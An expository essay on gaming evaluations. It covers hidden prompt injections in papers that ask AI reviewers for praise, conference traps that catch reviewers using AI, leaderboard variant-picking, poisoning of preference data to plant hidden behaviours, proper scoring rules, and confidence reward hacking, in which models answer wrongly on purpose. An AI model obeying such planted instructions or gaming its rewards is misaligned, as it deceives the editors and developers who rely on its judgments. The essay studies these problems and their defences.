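Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the author didn't need to know which model would review the paper. An editor would struggle to tell the reworded abstract from one that had been polished in the ordinary way.

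Other authors have put instructions to the AI reviewer in their papers. Placing instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its own instructions and the paper as text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from material to assess. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers, using white text or tiny type. Most were in computer science, according to an excerpt quoted in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025).

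Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another. The true number was probably higher, because an author can hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before making the paper public.

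It's less clear how well these instructions worked. Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the person using the model had explicitly asked for criticism.

One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that someone setting a real trap would ask for something harmless and easy to recognize, but all these instructions were requests for praise.

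Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper that contained them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an instruction that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found in a preprint, in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. The journal version didn't contain the instruction, as one would expect from Lin's explanation.

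In August 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer was caught hiding instructions to AI systems in court filings and responded by hiding more, according to Masnick and Moody in *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt.

### Conferences set their own traps

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treats a hidden request for a good review as misconduct, even though it had banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models to write reviews. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares such a request to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. The organizers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers about a week before the conference, so they reported the authors and let the papers stand.

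In 2026 ICML hid its own instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases was strong evidence of AI use. The organizers checked every match by hand and estimated the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

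ICML applied the test only to reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. It caught 506 of them using one, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all reviews. ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own work considered, and it rejected 497 papers because the author reviewing in return had broken the agreement.

The trap catches only careless reviewers. Others can remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's review, and people discussed the method publicly for most of the review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents who had been under the ban admitted using a language model in an anonymous survey after the conference. Some of them may have used it in ways the trap could not detect, such as asking about a method without uploading the paper.

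The ban may also matter less than the dispute suggests. ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the ban or to a policy allowing limited AI help. Dudík reports almost no difference in scores or final decisions. But many reviewers ignored the policies, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if everyone handed their reviews to a model.

The NeurIPS machine learning conference used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist who said treating reviewers as suspects damages trust. Auer had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden text, but he withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had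 strongly supported it.

Conferences can screen submissions for hidden text by comparing the words in the file with the words visible on the page, and search engines have used similar checks on websites. This can't stop an author who rewords the abstract, because every word is visible. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives each paper an AI review alongside the human reviews, but the AI review has no score to inflate. A flattering AI review might still influence the people who read it.

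### Publishing the best of many scores

AI companies are outsiders too when they compete on a leaderboard that someone else runs. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models. A lead of 400 points means voters are expected to prefer the leading model by ten to one.

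*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, in which they asked each unnamed model who had made it. This revealed private tests that the public records left out. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 variants over the three months. Some of these attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best.

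Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, and each score is the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The best score falls below x only if all N scores do, so if a single score has probability F(x) of falling below x, the best score has probability F(x)ᴺ. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 27 scores is on average 2.0σ above the true value. The chance of scoring at least 2σ too high rises from 2% for a single variant to 46% for the best of 27.

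After n votes, σ is about 347/√n points, assuming no ties and evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true value on average.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess in units of σ | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
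| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Luck usually makes a score too low as often as too high. A company that picks the highest of 27 scores can count on an error in its favour, so it can use regressional Goodhart deliberately.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. The margins do overlap, but a company that could choose between the two scores would still have published the higher one.

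The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent gains from its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If the company chose its variant after 1,000 votes, another 1,000 votes would halve the expected error, but the company may already have announced its ranking by then.

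They also disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and applied it to everyone. Both have a stake in the dispute, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending that leaderboard.

Real variants differ in quality, and LMArena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if votes reflect what users need, but a company can also tune a variant to please voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had tested was "customized" for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

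Singh and colleagues also measured what a company could gain by training on questions and answers from the site. They trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. On 500 questions taken from Arena, an AI judge preferred their answers to those of a standard comparison model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't extend to that test. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment. The models may have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, or they may have learned a style that the AI judge rated highly.

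Arena's April 2026 rules let every provider test several private variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also removes a model offered for early public use if the version later released differs. New votes correct for lucky scores but not for a model designed to please voters, because the new voters will like it too.

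### Corrupting what the judge learns

An author who sways an AI reviewer changes the score of one paper, but someone who corrupts the human ratings used to train a reward model can change how the model scores every answer of a certain kind.

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 concern a certain company's products. In 700 of those, people prefer a frank answer to a flattering one. If the company arranges for 401 more comparisons favouring flattery, flattery wins by 701 to 700. These additions make up 0.4% of the data. If people preferred frankness at the same rate on every subject, reversing the preference across the whole dataset would take more than 40,000 additions.

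A narrow majority can be enough to make the reward model score flattering answers about the company slightly higher, and training will then push the language model towards those answers. The same will happen to every other model trained with that reward model. Deleting the false ratings later won't repair these models unless the developer retrains them.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a hostile rater reversed some preferences. The final model then wrote unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word. *SAFER* (2025) cites another experiment in which corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour. That experiment trained the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*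 (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently safer, because they often generalize the corrupted behaviour more strongly.

However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add many false comparisons. The results may be compatible, because changing one narrow behaviour can take much less data than changing a model's behaviour in general.

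Leaderboard votes can become training data too. Singh and colleagues report that companies could request a fifth of the data involving their own models, including people's votes. They also cite research showing that voters can work out which unnamed model wrote an answer and vote to help or harm it. Rigging votes to change a ranking might also affect how companies train their next models.

Developers can filter out suspicious ratings, such as those that several reward models predict poorly. But such a filter may also remove honest ratings from people with unusual preferences, and a patient attacker can submit mostly ordinary ratings to avoid standing out.

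## Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

Authors hide instructions to AI reviewers because a false signal benefits them more than a true one. A principal who asks for a probability and later sees the outcome can set the payment so that an honest report earns the highest expected payment. A *scoring rule* turns the reported probability and the outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

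Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Under the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, she loses (1 − q)² if she reports q and it rains, and q² if it stays dry. Her expected loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when q = 0.7. She expects to lose 0.21 if she honestly reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.9, and 0.30 if she reports 1.

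A linear scoring rule rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q, losing 1 − q when it rains and q when it doesn't, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she does best by reporting that rain is certain (q = 1).

Her score under the logarithmic rule is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her expected score, 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), is also highest at q = 0.7. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, but under the logarithmic rule a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite loss.

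### Proper rules and convex curves

Both rules belong to the large family of proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the family's general description from McCarthy's work in 1956 through later extensions. Leonard Savage used proper rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl.

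Under the Brier score, with losses counted as negative scores, an honest forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p expects to score −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The expected score from reporting 0.7 is a straight line, which rises from −0.49 at p = 0, for someone certain it will stay dry, to −0.09 at p = 1, for someone certain it will rain. The line touches the curve at p = 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else, so only someone who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. To design a new rule, one can draw another bowl-shaped curve and take its tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's height at p = 0 is the score if it stays dry, and its height at p = 1 is the score if it rains.

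Small adjustments can make a proper scoring rule improper. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a standard forecast by the largest possible improvement, to compare places where the weather is easy to predict with places where it is hard. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a worse case at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier losses over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. The forecaster therefore minimizes

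0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²

and her best report is 74%. On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, early forecasts were too high in the way this rule rewards, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately.

### Waiting for the answer

Even an unadjusted proper rule works only if the outcome becomes known and the forecaster still cares about her score when it does. Judgments with no observable answer, such as the quality of an essay, need a different method. Long delays are also a problem. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who wrote, about a question on antitrust suits against technology companies, that a "yes" would earn a lot of points but a "no" would probably take five years, by which time the points wouldn't matter.

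Forecasters can also protect an average score by avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average Brier loss of 0.09 has an incentive to skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Even if she knows that probability exactly, she should expect an honest answer to increase her average loss.

### When the forecaster has something else to gain

Suppose an umbrella shop pays the forecaster b·q, so that she earns more for a higher forecast of rain, and the principal multiplies her Brier score by k. If she believes p, her expected total is

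bq − k(q − p)² − kp(1 − p)

The slope with respect to q is b − 2k(q − p), which is zero at

q = p + b/(2k)

With b = 0.2 and k = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.8. The lie earns her 0.02 from the shop and lowers her expected score by 0.01. Raising k to 10 brings her report down to 0.71, but the principal then has ten times as much money at stake on each forecast. No finite k makes her completely honest, because the penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, so a small enough lie always earns her more from the shop than it loses her in score.

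A forecaster may also have a stake in the decision that her forecast informs. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Suppose the mayor hires the hall when the forecast probability of rain is at least 0.5, and the hire is worth 0.04 points of score to the forecaster. Under the ordinary Brier score, she will report 0.5 whenever she believes the probability is between 0.3 and 0.5, because the lie worsens her expected score by less than 0.2², or 0.04. If she believes it is 0.2, she will report 0.2.

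Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the forecaster's pay whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. This restores honesty if the mayor knows the gain exactly. If he knows each possible gain only to within a range of width δ, she can still profit from lying, but by no more than 2δ. The damage is also limited because she is most tempted to lie when her belief is close to the mayor's threshold, where he loses little by choosing wrongly. The remedy is least useful against a forecaster who conceals her stake, the kind of agent Manheim and Garrabrant had in mind when they described adversarial misalignment.

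### Contests that pay only the winner

A prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The scoring rule is still proper, but she now wants to beat her rival's score rather than maximize her own expected score.

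People do this in practice. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data science site Kaggle said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster in a five-question tournament against 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 16.2% of the time when distorting a single answer. The advantage was much smaller with ten or more questions.

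Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest whose winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their solution is to pick the winner by lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning can be a half plus half the amount by which her score exceeds the other's. Neither can change the other's score, so each does best by maximizing her own expected score, and under a proper rule she does that by reporting honestly. But if the two forecasters above report 0.8 and 0.9 and the event happens, the more accurate one wins only 51.5% of the time. The best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of unrelated events grows, if each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. *WOMAC* (2025) objects that lotteries add noise to the choice of winner, which is already noisy.

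Exaggeration may not always hurt the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite an analysis in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can use honest reports.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1956, McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Some forecasters can influence it directly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models people who bet on a vote and then take part in it. A forecaster may also influence an event just by publishing a forecast.

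Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Suppose 0.7 is the only fixed point, and each increase of 0.1 in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.02. Under the Brier score, the forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.77, which makes the true probability about 0.71. The error lowers her score slightly, but pushing the event towards certainty makes it easier to predict, which raises her score by more. Her influence over the event therefore distorts her report as an outside stake would, even if she has no such stake.

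The effect can be much larger. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula for readers' reactions has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, meaning that these forecasts match the probability of a run after readers react. Honest forecasts of 10% or 90% have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But a forecast of 100% raises the true probability to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that only minimized its expected loss would therefore forecast 100%, making a run very likely and slightly overstating its probability.

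Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range. When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the principal likes. But the rule is impractical because the stakes must vary enormously. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

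They suggest a training procedure in which the developer holds the true probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updates the probabilities and repeats. Forecasts that settle under this procedure are fixed points, and the forecaster gets no reward for choosing among them. The stable forecast here is the honest one, whereas for the employer who kept raising its hiring bar, a stable rule was worse than the optimal one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

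### Training language models with proper rules

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers by paying 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also asked the model for its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier loss:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, a 7-billion-weight model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier term it was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions the error was still 0.21, though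 training for correctness alone gave 0.46.

The model controls the event it forecasts, which is whether its own answer is right. If the Brier loss were the whole reward, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Adding a reward for correctness prevents it if the Brier loss isn't weighted too heavily. A calibrated model with probability p of being right then expects a reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p, so it should always give its best answer. If the Brier loss counts double, the model expects 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. On those questions it would do better to be wrong on purpose, with zero confidence. If the unbounded logarithmic rule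 is added to a reward for correctness instead, there are always some hard questions on which this trick raises the expected reward. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on real datasets sometimes exploited such rewards, while rewards designed to prevent the trick were resistant to it.

Forecasting world events avoids this problem. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from the news, using five strictly proper scoring rules in separate runs, and tested it on 965 others. The average Brier loss fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with either the Brier or the logarithmic rule. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier rule and 0.043 with the logarithmic rule, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. Honest forecasts earn the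 best expected score under all five rules, but the rules still produced models that forecast differently. Most of the comparison rests on one run per rule.

Calibration error is a poor target by itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that always forecasting an event's overall frequency can give a calibration error of zero. In Turtel and colleagues' test, 28.5% of the answers were "yes", so a program that always said 28.5% would have had perfect calibration but a Brier loss of 0.204, which is worse than the untrained model's.

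A proper reward can also fail because of how the training software processes it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a common training method that divides the differences in reward between sampled answers by their spread. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7 and the model samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. The higher forecast scores better 70% of the time. The logarithmic rule offsets this with a larger loss the other 30% of the time, but dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Training then favors 0.8, which scores better more often, over the accurate forecast of 0.7.

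Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene experiments. The model's calibration error was 0.29 when training divided rewards by their standard deviation on each question, and 0.04 without this division. Turtel and colleagues left the division out to preserve the incentives of their scoring rules.

Another advantage of training on past events is that a forecast can't change them. The developer must still keep the answers out of the material the model reads, and the proof in *AlphaBet* (2026) that its reward favours honest forecasts assumes that no outcomes leak. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on live questions and scores them after the events have happened. This makes leaks less likely, but if people acted on the forecasts before the events, training could reward a model for influencing the outcomes.

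## Measuring without a known answer: peer prediction and mechanism design

A proper scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but nobody observes the true quality of an essay. A principal who wants honest marks can still compare one marker's report with another's. *Mechanism design* can be used to work out whether this gives markers an incentive to report honestly. It is the branch of economics that starts from the result a principal wants and looks for rules that lead self-interested agents to produce it.

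### Rules that make honesty the best choice

The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to one bidder. If the best rival bid is £80, she gains £20 by bidding £100, and she can't gain more by bidding less, because her bid doesn't set the price. If the best rival bid is £120, she can win only by paying £20 more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding £100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice a *dominant strategy*. They call a rule *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is the agent's best choice, given stated assumptions.

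If winners pay their own bids instead, bidders understate what the painting is worth to them. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between £0 and £100, each does best to bid half her value if the other does the same. The auctioneer could get the same result with honest reports by asking bidders for their values and charging the winner half of what she reported. The *revelation principle* generalizes this. Any result that agents' strategies produce in equilibrium under one rule can also come from a rule that asks for honest reports and carries out those strategies for the agents. So if no rule with an honest equilibrium achieves a result, no other rule will either.

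In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that don't use chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter always gets her way or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. For example, the supporter of a hopeless candidate may do better by ranking her second choice first. The limit doesn't apply to auctions, because they use money and the designer knows that everyone would rather pay less. It doesn't apply to schemes that pay people to mark essays either, but only if the markers care about their pay and not about which essay wins.

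### Predicting another rater's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows that paying raters for agreeing with each other can give them a reason to lie. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is poor. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect that the product is poor, but should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good experience. If a review site pays her for matching the next review, she will falsely report a good experience.

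Their alternative, *peer prediction*, uses her report to forecast another buyer's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The site forecasts a 54% chance that the other buyer will report a good experience if she reports a bad one, and a 71% chance if she reports a good one. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who had a bad experience expects to score −0.69 if she reports it truthfully and about −0.76 if she reports a good one instead. She doesn't have to calculate this herself, as long as she trusts the site to do it correctly.

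Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium* here, meaning each buyer does best by being honest if all the others are. This is a weaker guarantee than the auction's, because it depends on what the others do. If everyone else always reports a good experience, a buyer does best to do the same. Everyone then scores −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. The site also has to know how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies its buyers.

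The psychologist Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes the need for that knowledge by asking each person for two things, an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The prediction earns a proper score. The answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's.

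In the product example, if the product is poor, 55% of buyers report a bad experience but the average prediction is only 37.5%, so a report of a bad experience scores 0.38. If the product is good, the same report scores −0.73. A buyer who had a bad experience believes there is a 79% chance that the product is poor, so she expects to score 0.15 with an honest report and −0.19 with a false one.

The buyers must still share the same beliefs about products in general. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, add that the serum's guarantee requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, which is impractical when each essay gets three or four markers. A later version works for small groups, but it gives the highest possible reward to a group that always gives the same answer.

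### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that each rater judges several items. Their rule pays two raters for agreeing on an item they both judged, then subtracts the rate at which their reports on different items agree. Suppose two teachers mark essays as pass or fail. Half the essays deserve to pass, and each teacher judges correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Honest teachers agree on a shared essay when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their marks for two different essays agree half the time.

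| What both teachers do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across different essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pass every essay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each essay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pass the longer half of the essays | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More generally, if raters are right with probability p and a share P of the items is good, honest raters score an average of 2(2p − 1)²P(1 − P). (The paper's formula omits the 2, which doesn't affect its conclusions.) The score shrinks when nearly all the items are good or nearly all are bad. If 95% of the essays deserved to pass, honest teachers would average only 0.034, and the principal would have to pay about five times as much per point to give them the same incentive to read carefully.

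Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in their model pays more. Reversing every mark pays equally well, but they show that even a small chance of meeting a trusted rater rules it out. They assume that raters don't know who their partners are and so can't collude.

### When something else is easier to agree on

The last row of the table lies outside the model, in which a rater can only judge quality or guess. Real raters can also go by other features, such as length. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, and both teachers pass the longer half of the essays. They always agree on a shared essay, so they score 0.50, almost three times as much as honest teachers, without reading anything. They don't need to discuss this beforehand if each expects the other to go by length. If only one of them went back to honest marking, that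 teacher would score 0.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no formula solves this if it relies only on the raters' reports and must work without knowledge of how their observations are distributed. If such a formula can elicit two kinds of observation, it rewards one at least as much as the other, and nothing in the formula identifies which one concerns quality. When the irrelevant kind is rewarded at least as much, raters gain nothing by reporting quality honestly. If judging quality also takes effort and observing the irrelevant feature takes none, every rater prefers to report the irrelevant feature.

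A principal who suspects that raters judge essays by length can calculate the agreement to subtract using only essays of similar length. Teachers who pass long essays then agree as often on two different long essays as on the same one, so their score falls to 0. *Conditional mutual information* generalizes this by measuring what two reports have in common beyond what a third fact, such as length, already predicts. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses measures of this family to score language models' judgments against reference judgments that need not be correct. But the principal has to think of length first, and raters can switch to judging by grammatical mistakes or formatting.

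The other remedy is to check some reports against a trusted judgment. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying for the unchecked reports, a fixed sum and a peer-prediction score. They prove that, under mild conditions, the fixed sum requires no more checks than any general peer-prediction rule they knew of.

Suppose reading an essay properly costs a teacher effort worth 0.03 points, and an examiner who is always right checks a share c of the marks. A checked teacher scores by the same formula, with the examiner as the partner. An honest teacher then expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, and one who goes by length expects 0. With a fixed sum for unchecked essays, honest work pays if 0.3c is more than 0.03, so the examiner must check just over 10% of the marks. If unchecked essays earn the peer score, teachers are better off all being honest than all going by length only if

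0.3c + 0.18(1 − c) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − c)

which requires the examiner to check more than 56%. The peer scores reward the teachers for coordinating on length, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as too wasteful at the scale they had in mind. Their disagreement with Gao and colleagues depends largely on whether raters have something easy to coordinate on, and with essays they plainly do. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks as a burden, not the points awarded, which suits a university course better than a company that pays in cash. They report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe a proposal that arranges students in layers, where trusted staff check the top layer and each layer's marks serve as the check on the layer below. This reduces the work for staff, but every student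 has to know which layer they are in.

All of these checks require someone who can judge the work, so they are least available where a principal most wants them, such as for answers from an AI system that knows more than its examiners.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to that case. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second model's. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, because the score depends only on how much one answer helps it predict another.

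To test the method as a training reward, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive examples so that it gave false answers. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million weights. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-weight judge restored less.

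Qiu and colleagues also tested whether honest models scored higher than deceptive ones. An expert with 360 million weights gave the honest version of a 3-billion-weight model a higher score than the deceptive version on 80% of questions. But when a 3-billion-weight expert scored a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the honest version scored higher only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Across all the experiments, weaker experts tended to do better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer on its own and has to rely on the other models' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

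The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A principal who used the scores to choose a model for general knowledge would tend to choose a less accurate one.

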